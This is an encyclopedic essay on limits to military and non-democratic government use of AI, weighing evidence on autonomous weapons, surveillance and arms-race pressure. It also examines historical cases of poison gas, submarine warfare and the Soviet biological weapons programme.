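# Military and undemocratic government use of AI, and the pressure to disregard limits on it

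## Limits on state use of AI, and why armies and non-democratic governments are expected to keep fewer of them

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort satellite images, pick out targets, steer drones, recognise faces and censor text. The limits discussed here are rules that restrict what governments may do with AI, whether set by statutes, military directives, suppliers' contracts, AI companies' public pledges, the training of the models or agreements between states.

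Many people expect armed forces and non-democratic states to keep fewer limits on their use of AI than other users do. (A non-democratic state is one where voters cannot remove their rulers in free elections, and independent courts and press do not hold those rulers to account.) Many also expect competition to weaken the limits that companies and states adopt by choice, including limits they would have liked to keep. If both expectations are right, limits will be weakest where AI can do the most damage, and nobody should rely much on promises to keep them. A 2026 dispute between the American AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon, over military uses that the company wanted to rule out, is one recent test among several. There are plausible arguments both for these expectations and against them, and we can only tell which are right from what states and companies actually do.

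### Who can enforce a limit, and who can drop it

On paper, law is the firmest kind of limit. Courts apply it, and an army that wants to escape it must persuade the legislature or defy the courts. The most important law for armed forces is the law of armed conflict, the international rules on whom and what a force may attack in war and with what precautions. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Schneider interviewed Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons. Horowitz stressed that the legal duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to keep civilian harm in proportion apply to a bow and arrow as much as to an AI system. But courts have little power to enforce these rules between enemies while the fighting lasts. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow explains compliance mainly by reciprocity,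 meaning that each side follows a rule because the other could stop following it.

Military policy binds everyone below the official who signed it, and that official's successor can rewrite it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, for instance, governs how the department develops and fields autonomous weapons. Schneider asked what good such rules would do if the people at the top ignore them and no inspector general is left to object. Horowitz answered that this would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, and was not specific to AI. His answer is fair, but it concedes that a policy's effect depends on the officials who apply it.

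A supplier can also write limits into its contract. It can enforce them by going to court or withdrawing the product, but it loses them if the customer insists on other terms or buys elsewhere. The broadest term a government can ask for is "any lawful use", which leaves the law as the only limit on how it uses the system. A supplier can also enforce some contract terms technically. Horowitz told Schneider that weapons acting on their own generally have no data link, so a company that offers its model only through the cloud generally keeps it out of such weapons, while still helping with planning or logistics.

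Only the company and people who can embarrass it, such as staff and customers, can enforce a company pledge. The company can also withdraw the pledge overnight.

A refusal occurs when a model declines a request because of how its maker trained or configured it, and it takes effect without anyone watching. The maker can later train the model to stop refusing. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters, a ministry with competent engineers can do the same without the maker's permission. Not every refusal limits a state. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) connects refusals with authoritarian information control, which aims less at criticism of the government than at anything that lets citizens see that others share their views and might act on them. A model that refuses to discuss such things limits citizens on the government's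 behalf.

States can also agree on limits with each other. Sixty countries have endorsed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) classes the declaration as a confidence-building measure, which is looser than arms control. Treaties are more binding, but they can lapse, as the New START treaty on American and Russian warheads did in February 2026, and they usually need verification, a way for each party to check that the other is complying. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors verified compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Moscow had two missiles that looked identical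 from outside, only one of which the treaty banned, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

Inspectors have no measurement for AI comparable to that neutron count. AI also has both civilian and military uses, so civilian work can serve or hide military work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that would let a state prove that its civilian AI runs only in known civilian data centres. Verifying that a rival's drone contains such a chip is much harder.

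A limit is voluntary if those who keep it can drop it without breaking a law or treaty. Pledges, refusals, military policies and political declarations are voluntary. Contract terms are partly voluntary, because the supplier can waive them at any time but the customer is bound by them until the contract ends.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a person. For example, warships carry a rapid-firing gun called the Phalanx. When more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that picks them out and shoots them down. Horowitz told Schneider that some forty militaries have deployed systems of this general sort since the early 1980s.

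A decision-support system proposes targets or actions for a person to approve. The Maven Smart System, which American commanders use, gathers classified and open information about enemy forces on one screen and can recommend courses of action, but it does not fire weapons.

A rule against autonomous weapons therefore does not restrict Maven, even though officers can rely on it heavily. Horowitz describes experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events the aid had not flagged, and they followed its advice even when their training and other, fully valid indicators contradicted it. Psychologists call this automation bias. Horowitz worries about it more than about rogue drones, and most of all among senior leaders, who may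 not be subject to the same training and procedures as soldiers in the field.

### What armies gain, and why they may still hold back

Armies have their own reasons to want few limits on AI, the most obvious being speed. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, spoke of operating at "machine speed", which would let a force act faster than its opponent can decide and respond. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a test in which an AI system consistently beat an experienced F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights, with manoeuvres too fast and precise for a human to counter. It also gives cost and jamming as reasons for autonomy. A remotely piloted drone is of little use once the enemy cuts its radio link, but one that can finish the attack alone remains a threat. These are all reasons to resist rules that keep a person in the decision. Paul Scharre, a former US Army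 Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Luisa Rodriguez that competition for speed might eventually push humans out of the loop, though he expects the shift to take decades.

Armies also have reasons to keep their AI secret. An army that explains how its system picks targets gives the enemy hints about how to fool it, and Horowitz notes that disclosure could help a rival make its own AI more reliable. This secrecy leaves outsiders with little to review. The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* criticizes the lack of evidence that military AI complies with human rights law or with basic safety engineering. Missing evidence does not prove a violation, but it does mean that compliance with many limits depends on insiders.

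Horowitz thinks this view misjudges soldiers. Militaries want their systems to work, and an unsafe or unpredictable weapon does not work. They also dislike giving up control, especially over nuclear weapons. In 2016, while the US Air Force was developing its B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its bomber and missile forces said he wanted to keep a man in the loop. If anything, armies can be too cautious. Union generals in the American Civil War stuck to muzzle-loading rifles when breech-loaders were already mature, which probably hurt their armies somewhat on the battlefield. Today the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems is a key obstacle to its adoption by the American military.

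This objection is strong for limits that guard against malfunction, because armies will often keep those without outside pressure. It is much weaker where AI does its job well. A commander has no selfish reason to hold back a system that tracks people accurately, or one that finds lawful and unlawful targets alike at great speed. Horowitz also identifies reasons why military caution may fail. Users tend to trust a new technology too much in its early years, and political leaders may be in more of a hurry than their officers. A state that doubts whether its nuclear forces would survive a first strike also has more reason to risk automation, which may explain Russian interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers.

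### Rulers whom fewer people can refuse

Non-democratic governments are expected to keep fewer limits on AI because fewer people can refuse them. In a working democracy, a court can stop a surveillance programme, a newspaper can expose it, voters can remove the minister responsible and a company can turn down the contract. Where the ruler controls the courts and the press, these refusals are dangerous or impossible. The police and soldiers who carry out orders may still refuse, but AI reduces the need for them. Feldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, says that one of AI's main attractions for autocrats, along with cheaper surveillance, is that they depend less on agents who may be disloyal. Horowitz makes a similar argument about armies. A fighter squadron gives weapons to pilots who could turn them on the regime, while a few loyalists at a central command post could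 run a much larger robotic force.

*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni et al., 2026) disputes the general assumption that AI favours autocracies because no oversight constrains them. One reason to doubt it is that autocrats centralise force for fear of losing control of it, so they may hesitate to delegate anything to a machine. Horowitz suspects, however, that distrust of their own people will eventually outweigh this hesitation. Autocrats also still need human enforcers, who can shirk, defect or disobey, as *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) points out. They may also not know what their own data mean.

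People who fear punishment hide what they think, so a repressive government's data describe what citizens dare to say. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argued that machine learning would not solve this problem and might well make it worse, since few critics are around to correct a system's errors. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested a similar idea in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. As Farrell (2023) recounts in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Yang scored ten million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo with a political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. Yang found that AI censorship becomes less accurate as repression increases, especially during political crises, when a regime most needs it. More data of the same kind hardly helped, but uncensored Chinese-language posts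 from Twitter did help.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, add a difficulty that better data would not remove. If a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime, it will probably catch nearly all of the ten. It will also flag 1 percent of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a real threat. The regime can make the system less sensitive and miss more opponents, or more sensitive and punish more innocent people. Greater accuracy would reduce both kinds of error, but the regime would still have to trade one against the other.

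How much any of this hurts a dictator is less certain. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model in which heavy repression hides the ruler's popularity from the opposition as well as from the ruler. A ruler who controls the police may be able to tolerate that shared ignorance.

A tool's poor performance is no substitute for restraint by the government using it. If a system raises ten thousand false alarms, the police may question or detain ten thousand people, who have no independent court to hear their complaints. Failure does sometimes force a government to retreat. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how Beijing abruptly loosened its covid controls after protests in late 2022. An app with colour-coded health ratings had helped to enforce those controls. The authorities later detained some of the protesters. Public anger limited the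 government in part as a court might have, but it established no rule that citizens could invoke later.

### Democracies under pressure

The claim that non-democratic states keep fewer limits has to be tested against the record of democracies, which is less flattering than one might expect. In peacetime, surveillance infrastructure is also spreading beyond historically authoritarian regimes, as *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes. AI sharply cuts the cost and labour of surveillance for any government that wants it.

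Data on wartime conduct cover a century, though they concern older weapons. Morrow found that democracies which ratify a treaty on the laws of war are more likely to comply with it, while ratification makes no difference to how non-democracies behave. This supports the usual view. But Valentino, Huth and Croco, studying all wars between states from 1900 to 2003, found no evidence that signatories of the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians than non-signatories did, even when the signatories were democracies. Regime type did not explain the differences either. Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, found that over the same period democracies were significantly more likely than non-democracies to kill more than fifty thousand noncombatants.

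These results may conflict less than they seem to, because Morrow studied compliance with a range of wartime rules, while the other two studies looked at civilian deaths. A democracy could follow the rules on prisoners while bombing or starving cities. Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, argues that desperate states target civilians to limit their own losses and force the enemy to quit, as in Britain's starvation blockade of Germany in the First World War. Downes's *Targeting Civilians in War* adds that democracies could keep to their norms when they quickly defeated much weaker enemies, as in the Gulf War of 1991. *Victims of War*, a review of the book in Wilson Quarterly, argues that regime type mattered more than Downes allows, at least in the two world wars.

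On balance, the evidence seems good enough to reject a simple division between democracies that keep limits and other governments that do not. How badly a war is going may matter at least as much as who is fighting it. It is unclear whether this also holds for AI, since most democracies have not yet fought a desperate war using AI.

### Rivals who drop their limits

The remaining premise concerns competition. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says that states may feel forced to put advanced AI into their militaries quickly to keep up with rivals, even where a malfunction could be catastrophic. Grey and Segerie expect this pressure to reduce testing and oversight, and to leave only those willing to compromise on safety in the race. Formal models of races make the same reasoning precise, and their results are more varied.

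Rivalry between countries creates pressure to disregard limits on AI, and it is also used as an argument against them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples of this argument. Vice President Vance told a 2025 summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and in the same speech warned of authoritarian regimes using AI for military and surveillance purposes. OpenAI said in a submission to the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

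Abiri objects that states gain very little by giving up safeguards, because AI spreads fast. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a state that gives up a safeguard for a lead of a few months soon has neither the safeguard nor the lead. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) questions whether there is a race at all, because military spending on AI was far too low to count as one. That judgement is now dated. Abiri's argument holds up better, but it concerns what governments would do if they reasoned well. A government that believes its rival is about to pull ahead will feel pressure to drop its safeguards whether or not the lead would last, and in the middle of a war it may care only about the next few months.

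It is also hard to tell whether competition made a company or ministry drop a limit, because one that wanted to drop it anyway has a strong incentive to blame a competitor. Finding out requires checking whether the competitor had moved first and whether anyone inside the organization resisted.

### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to ten cases. Three involve earlier weapons and dual-use technologies: poison gas and submarines before the two world wars, the Soviet biological weapons programme, and exports of armed drones. The fourth covers models and experiments on races between rivals. The other six concern AI: its use by China, its use by both sides in Ukraine, its use to select targets in Gaza and Iran, the rules on autonomous weapons since 2012, Google's pledge on weapons, and Anthropic's restrictions.

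1. What was the limit? The exact wording matters. Horowitz complained to Schneider that nobody knows what "fully autonomous weapons" means, and a party can keep a vague limit while doing nearly anything it likes.
2. Who could enforce it? This means someone with both the power to impose a cost and some way of finding out about a breach.
3. What pressure did it meet? Battlefield losses, a rival's advance, money and political orders all count. A limit that nobody had much reason to break proves little by surviving.
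4. What happened? The party may have kept the limit, narrowed it, dropped it openly or broken it in secret, and a secret breach can look like compliance for decades.

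## Poison gas and submarines: limits agreed before two world wars

The main powers agreed to limit poison gas before the First World War and submarine attacks on merchant ships before the Second. Germany was the first to break each limit on a large scale, and democracies followed it both times. Most governments expected gas to return in the Second World War, but the armies fighting in Europe hardly used it. Because the same governments kept the limit on gas and abandoned the limit on submarines in the same war, comparing the two may show what makes a limit last.

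### Chlorine at Ypres

In a declaration drawn up at the 1899 peace conference at The Hague, the parties agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). The promise applied only between parties, and it lapsed in any war that a non-party joined. Britain did not accede until 30 August 1907, according to treaty papers from its foreign ministry, the FCDO (1907). Nobody had built such a projectile by 1899, and Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, think the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter.

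The declaration had no inspectors or court to enforce it. A government that broke it risked little more than retaliation in kind and the anger of neutral countries.

By early 1915 the armies on the western front had dug in, and neither side could advance. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) recounts that German officers were sceptical of gas but were persuaded to try it as a way to break the stalemate. On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. Chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical with uses such as bleaching, so the factories that made it for civilian customers could also supply an army, and its production gave no clear warning of an attack.

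Germany's defenders argued that the declaration did not apply because a cylinder is not a projectile. This had some support in the wording, but it was a poor defence because the Hague rules on land warfare separately forbade poison. The Germans also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces with artillery, which challenged the reason for having a ban. France had used tear gas in 1914, though not to kill. The British retaliated with chlorine at Loos in September 1915, and by 1918 all the main armies on the western front were using gas routinely, though it never broke the stalemate.

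The loophole gave Germany an excuse for using gas more than a motive to use it. A declaration that covered cylinders would have been harder to explain away, but a high command that hoped to win the war with gas would probably have used it anyway.

### A promise not to go first

After the war, at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on the first use of gas. A subcommittee of experts had unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon and banning only its use against cities and other large groups of noncombatants. The resulting treaty, which *Geneva Protocol negotiations* (2018) reprints, covered both submarines and gas. *Primary Documents* recounts that the US Senate passed it without a dissenting vote, but France objected to the submarine clauses. The treaty could not take effect without France,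 so the gas ban never came into force.

Governments tried again in 1925, at a Geneva conference on the arms trade. The Americans wanted to prohibit exports of gas for use in war. France instead proposed a protocol against using it, and Poland asked to add bacteriological weapons, which governments addressed again in the biological weapons treaty of 1972. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) notes that the protocol's preamble repeated the condemnation of gas in earlier treaties. Price and Tannenwald argue that negotiators accepted the interwar bans because they seemed only to restate an existing rule. The Hague declaration served as a precedent even though it had failed completely in the war.

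Exaggerated warnings about gas also strengthened the case for a ban. In Britain and the United States, chemical manufacturers had warned of terrible new gases because they wanted tariffs, and the officers responsible for gas warfare had done the same to save their departments. Opponents of gas used the same frightening descriptions to argue for a ban. Gas was in fact easier to defend against than other recent offensive weapons.

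The protocol banned the use of gas but let states make and store it. Britain reserved the right to ignore the ban if an enemy did so first. In practice, the protocol was a promise not to use gas first, and states could still prepare to retaliate. Most major powers ratified it before the Second World War, but the United States and Japan did not. In the Senate, David Reed complained that the protocol would stop America from using gas against "the next savage race" it fought and leave it to use bayonets and shrapnel instead.

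Reed's phrase reflected a common distinction. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological weapons, describes how British forces used a new gas device against the Bolsheviks in 1919, before the protocol, and how Spain used gas against Berber rebels in Morocco between 1921 and 1927. Italy, which had ratified the protocol, gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36 and claimed that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. Japan used gas in China from the late 1930s. None of these victims could retaliate with gas. Many observers took the Ethiopian war as a sign that gas would be normal in the next European war.

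### Gas in the Second World War

Britain and Germany did not use poison gas against each other in the Second World War. When the war began, they promised each other not to use it first. Both also prepared for gas warfare, but they disregarded several incidents that might have started it.

During the German invasion of Poland, Polish defenders of a bridge at Jaslo used mustard gas and killed several Germans. The German army correctly assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered this. When the foreign ministry wanted to use the incident as propaganda, General Halder, the army's chief of staff, stopped it. In the summer of 1941, German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds. Their superiors decided that perhaps a single bomb had fallen and did not pursue the matter.

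The Allies behaved similarly. In December 1943 German aircraft hit an American ship in the Italian harbour of Bari. The ship carried gas bombs for use if Germany started gas warfare, and the gas killed about a thousand civilians as well as soldiers. Allied commanders censored the news and prepared a statement, in case it got out, that they would not use gas unless the enemy did. At Anzio, a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical munitions and a cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart, who believed him, that it was an accident. Legro, who collected these incidents, notes that the German officer would have been at a disadvantage if the message had been a lie.

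These commanders had no inspectors and trusted each other very little, but each side wanted the other to keep the limit, so it did not treat doubtful evidence as proof of a violation. This restraint applied only on the battlefield. During the same years, the Nazi state used gas to murder Jews and other prisoners in enormous numbers.

### Making merchant crews safe

German submarines sank merchant ships without warning in the First World War, which helped bring the United States into the war against Germany. The London naval treaty of 1930 turned the submarine rules discussed at Washington into binding law. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first bringing the passengers and crew to a place of safety, unless the ship resisted or persistently refused to stop. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and land or another vessel was near. The major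 powers, including Germany and Britain, confirmed the rule in a 1936 protocol.

The rule made submarines much less useful against merchant shipping. Submarines relied on hiding to survive, but to stop and search a ship they had to surface, where aircraft and warships could attack them. They also had little room to take a merchant crew aboard.

Hitler nevertheless ordered his captains to obey, because he hoped to avoid war with Britain and America. The order failed on the first day of the war with Britain. On 3 September 1939 Fritz-Julius Lemp, commanding the submarine U-30, torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. Lemp claimed he had mistaken the liner for an armed cruiser sailing without lights. But the *Athenia* was lit, the evening was clear and Lemp was close enough to see that it carried no guns.

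On 22 September a German naval staff paper proposed that the leadership silently approve attacks on darkened ships in waters where only British vessels sailed. Captains would write in their logs that they had mistaken the victims for warships. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, later testified that a staff officer had written the paper and that the navy never forwarded it. By October, Germany was largely attacking British merchant ships without restriction.

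Britain had meanwhile begun to arm merchant ships and told their crews to report submarines by radio and ram them if they could. Legro thinks that some British measures broke the spirit of the rule, if not its letter. German submariners cited these measures when they asked their superiors to lift the remaining restrictions. But the measures followed the sinking of the *Athenia*, and the German navy had trained for attacks on trade well before the war, so they cannot fully explain why Germany abandoned the rule.

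British submarines kept the rule for longer. In December 1939 HMS *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen*, surfaced and ordered it to stop, but a German aircraft drove the submarine away. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, so *Salmon* could lawfully have sunk it without warning. *Salmon*'s captain wrote that the navy had stressed international law to submarine commanders at the start of the war. On 8 May 1940, however, the Admiralty announced that its forces would sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway.

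The United States dropped the rule faster than any other country. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the navy's chief in Washington ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. Both countries were parties to the 1930 treaty. The order came too soon to be a response to any Japanese submarine campaign against American trade.

### Nimitz's evidence at Nuremberg

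After the war the Allies tried Dönitz at Nuremberg, partly for waging unrestricted submarine warfare. His lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, was allowed to send written questions to Chester Nimitz, the American admiral who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, and offered the answers in evidence on 2 July 1946, according to the Robert H. Jackson Center. Nimitz confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

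Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz* describes this as a *tu quoque* defence, which holds that an accuser cannot call something a crime after doing it too. But in the speech it quotes, Kranzbühler said that the Americans had acted lawfully and that their conduct raised the same question as Germany's about how far the London rule extended. This implied that if Nimitz had not broken the law, perhaps Dönitz had not either.

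The judges rejected that reading on two points. According to the judgment, which the history website PHDN reproduces, Dönitz broke the protocol by ordering his captains to sink neutral ships without warning in declared zones and not to rescue survivors. The defence had argued that aircraft made rescue impossible. The judges answered that this might be true, but a commander who could not rescue a crew had to let the ship pass. They declined to base any part of the sentence on these breaches, citing the Skagerrak order and Nimitz's answers.

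Few limits on warfare have such a good chance of being enforced. The rule was explicit, the accused was in custody, and the judges found a breach. But they imposed no penalty for it, because two of the governments that had set up the court had done much the same. A state that drops a limit in response to a rival may later be unable to punish that rival for breaking it.

### Why the gas limit held better

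*Fear of retaliation* explains much of why limits on gas held in the European war while limits on submarines did not. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, finds that states have generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons and generally failed to keep limits on attacking civilians. Reciprocity, which Morrow stresses elsewhere, fits the European war well, since both armies could have used gas and both would have suffered from it. In 1942 British officers preferred to ignore good evidence of Japanese gas attacks in China because they feared that retaliation would bring gas to India. Britain had much less to threaten at sea, because its surface fleet had already driven much of Germany's merchant shipping off the oceans and left few ships for British submarines to sink in return.

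Fear of retaliation does not explain, however, why the United States never used gas against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels. Price and Tannenwald point out that gas would have been very effective there and that Japan posed no threat of replying in kind. They also ask why armies should fear retaliation with gas more than with firebombs. Air forces on both sides burned cities even though they were certain to be bombed back.

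Gas may not have been worth using, since it slowed an advance, complicated supply and produced casualties who needed a lot of care, but this was less obvious at the time than it may appear now. According to a British review in 1939, chemical troops were expected to play a larger part than in the previous war, and tests that December persuaded the British that gas was a weapon of great potential value. Herman Ochsner, who headed German chemical warfare, believed that a surprise attack would have a considerable advantage.

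A narrower version of this argument is more convincing. An army that gave up gas still had artillery and high explosives, and in 1944 the British chiefs of staff did not want gas to take up space in bombers that could carry explosives and incendiaries. A submarine force that obeyed the London rule had no comparable substitute, so the rule required a greater military sacrifice, at least from parties that wanted to attack trade.

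Richard Price explains the restraint on gas as a moral taboo. He argues that the special horror of gas grew out of a series of political accidents, including the Hague declaration and the interwar scare campaign, rather than its physical effects, since other legal weapons are as cruel. In his account, the taboo kept gas from becoming a standard weapon, so armies were poorly prepared to use it, which made it easier to go on without it. As an example of the taboo, Legro notes that the Allies came to accept burning Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some of them still thought it illegitimate to use gas for the same purpose.

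Price adds, in an interview for BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, that even governments that used gas strengthened the taboo by refusing to admit they had used it, and that each further year without gas made the taboo stronger. Price (2013) observes in *The World's Red Line* that a gas attack in Syria moved foreign governments to act after more than 100,000 other casualties had not, which shows how strong the taboo had become.

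People also reviled submarine attacks on merchant ships, but the London rule held for only a few weeks of war, so revulsion alone was not enough to make a limit last. The gas taboo was also much weaker in 1939 than it is now, so its strength today is a poor guide to how much it restrained anyone then.

Legro, in *Cooperation under Fire*, attributes the difference to the armed services. Each service has a settled view of the right way to fight, which shapes its training, its plans and how it interprets ambiguous events. The German submarine force admired aggression and had built its doctrine around attacks on trade. When news of the *Athenia*'s sinking arrived, Hitler and the head of the navy could not believe that a German submarine was responsible. Only Dönitz, who had trained the captains, thought it likely. The Royal Navy believed in battleships and regarded the submarine as a weapon for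 weaker powers, so it lost little by obeying the rule. Both armies disliked gas, the British because officers resented the interference of civilian chemists, and the German because officers wanted a fast war of movement that gas would hinder.

Legro also tests his argument on the bombing of cities, which Britain and Germany had agreed to avoid. British bombers attacked the German town of Mönchengladbach in May 1940, and Germany, whose air force existed mainly to support the army, did not retaliate. On 24 August, twelve German bombers missed their targets and hit London. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and Britain sent about a hundred bombers against Berlin. The Royal Air Force had spent twenty years preparing for that kind of war. Some historians see other motives, and some think Germany had already broken the limit at Warsaw and Rotterdam.

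Legro's account explains the contrast between gas and submarines better than the others do, but two cases count against it as a general theory. German officers disliked gas but used it in 1915 when they were desperate for a breakthrough. Legro himself notes that the American navy neglected the submarine between the wars but ordered unrestricted submarine warfare on its first day of fighting. A service's habits seem to matter most while the leadership is content to leave things as they are, and they can give way quickly when it urgently wants a result.

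### Whether the form of government mattered

In the two main cases, non-democratic governments were the first to break the limits. Voters in imperial Germany could elect a parliament but not remove the emperor, who chose the chancellor. Nazi Germany began the attacks on merchant ships in 1939. Fascist Italy used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan, where the military had come to dominate the government, used it in China. These cases support the usual expectation that non-democratic governments are more likely to break such limits.

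Other cases fit it less well. Britain used gas in Russia in 1919, when the Hague declaration was no longer observed and no new ban had replaced it. Spain used gas in Morocco under a parliamentary government and then, from 1923, under a military dictatorship. Britain bombed German towns while Germany was still refraining from bombing British ones.

Form of government is an even worse guide to which states followed others in breaking the limits. Britain and France, both democracies, began using gas within months of Ypres. The United States, also a democracy, abandoned the submarine rule at once and made merchant ships the main target of its submarines in the Pacific. It cannot be said to have copied Japan, which mostly kept its submarines for use against warships. In WW2DB's *Interrogation Nav 70, Vice Admiral Paul Wenneker* (1945), the former German naval attaché in Tokyo told American officers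 that Berlin had repeatedly pressed Japan to put its full effort into attacking American merchant shipping. Japan's reasons for not doing so had little to do with law, since its submarines did sink merchant ships and some crews massacred survivors.

Nazi Germany also kept the limit on battlefield gas even when it had almost nothing left to lose. In 1945 its army moved chemical stocks out of the enemy's path so that no accident would give the Allies a pretext for using gas. It even proposed telling the Allies where the stocks were, but Hitler vetoed this. The historian Frederic Brown suggests that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks in those last weeks and that officers did not carry them out. The evidence is thin, but if he is right, the limit held because officers serving a dictatorship refused an order.

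## The Soviet biological weapons programme after the 1972 ban

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, banned germ weapons themselves, while the Geneva Protocol had banned only their use. The Soviet Union helped write the convention and, with Britain and the United States, became one of its three depositaries, the governments that hold the official text. It then broke the treaty for the rest of its existence by running the largest biological weapons programme any state is known to have run.

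### A treaty without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its work on them to defence. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts that he was then under pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. The American military lost little by this decision, since it had nuclear weapons and officials thought biological weapons had limited military use. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years in front of American and foreign reporters.

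Negotiators had always discussed biological and chemical weapons together until Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then worked out the final wording with the United States. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the two governments removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification from the British draft. The Soviet Union had rejected inspections in earlier arms talks. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons, so it probably saw little reason to insist on inspections.

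The treaty, which took effect in March 1975, forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. Parties may still hold dangerous microbes in types and quantities that they can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. The same culture can therefore be legal or illegal depending on its owner's intent. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

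### Biopreparat

At the end of 1971, a few months before the ban was signed, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of a Soviet programme that dated from the 1920s. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the decision largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov and Yefim Smirnov. Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist with good political connections, knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics in favour of the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Smirnov was the general in charge of biological warfare, and some of his colleagues thought his programme was useless.

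Several scientists who had worked in the programme said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and used them to get money for biology. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but if it is roughly true, part of the pressure to violate the treaty came from scientists competing for funds at home.

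In 1974 the government set up Biopreparat as a cover for the new programme. It appeared to be a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines but answered to a directorate of the military's General Staff. Much of its civilian work was real, and the Federation of American Scientists describes a staff split roughly evenly between developing weapons and working on cures and antidotes. A public decree of the same year promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave the new laboratories a civilian justification. At least seven or eight plants were ready to switch to making weapons if a major war approached.

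Estimates of the programme's size vary widely. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, including those of the defence, health and agriculture ministries. The Federation of American Scientists gives 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes, plus about 10,000 in the defence ministry's laboratories. A review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, quoted on the bookseller Abbey's page for the book, gives a figure as high as 65,000 people, apparently for 1928 to 1992. An exact figure may be impossible because it depends on whether to include vaccine researchers at institutes that also made weapons.

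The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme more secret than its nuclear weapons because only the biological programme was illegal. In the early 1990s American researchers interviewed senior Soviet planners at length about military strategy, but Zilinskas notes that the words "biology" and "biological" appear nowhere in the two resulting volumes. The main documents are still classified, and most of what outsiders know comes from defectors and former Biopreparat staff, who were not cleared to know how their leaders made decisions. The reasons for the programme's expansion are therefore less certain than the expansion itself.

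### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a closed city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident that October and later put the dead at about a thousand. American analysts re-examined their satellite pictures from that spring and saw what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city. The Soviet government said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals.

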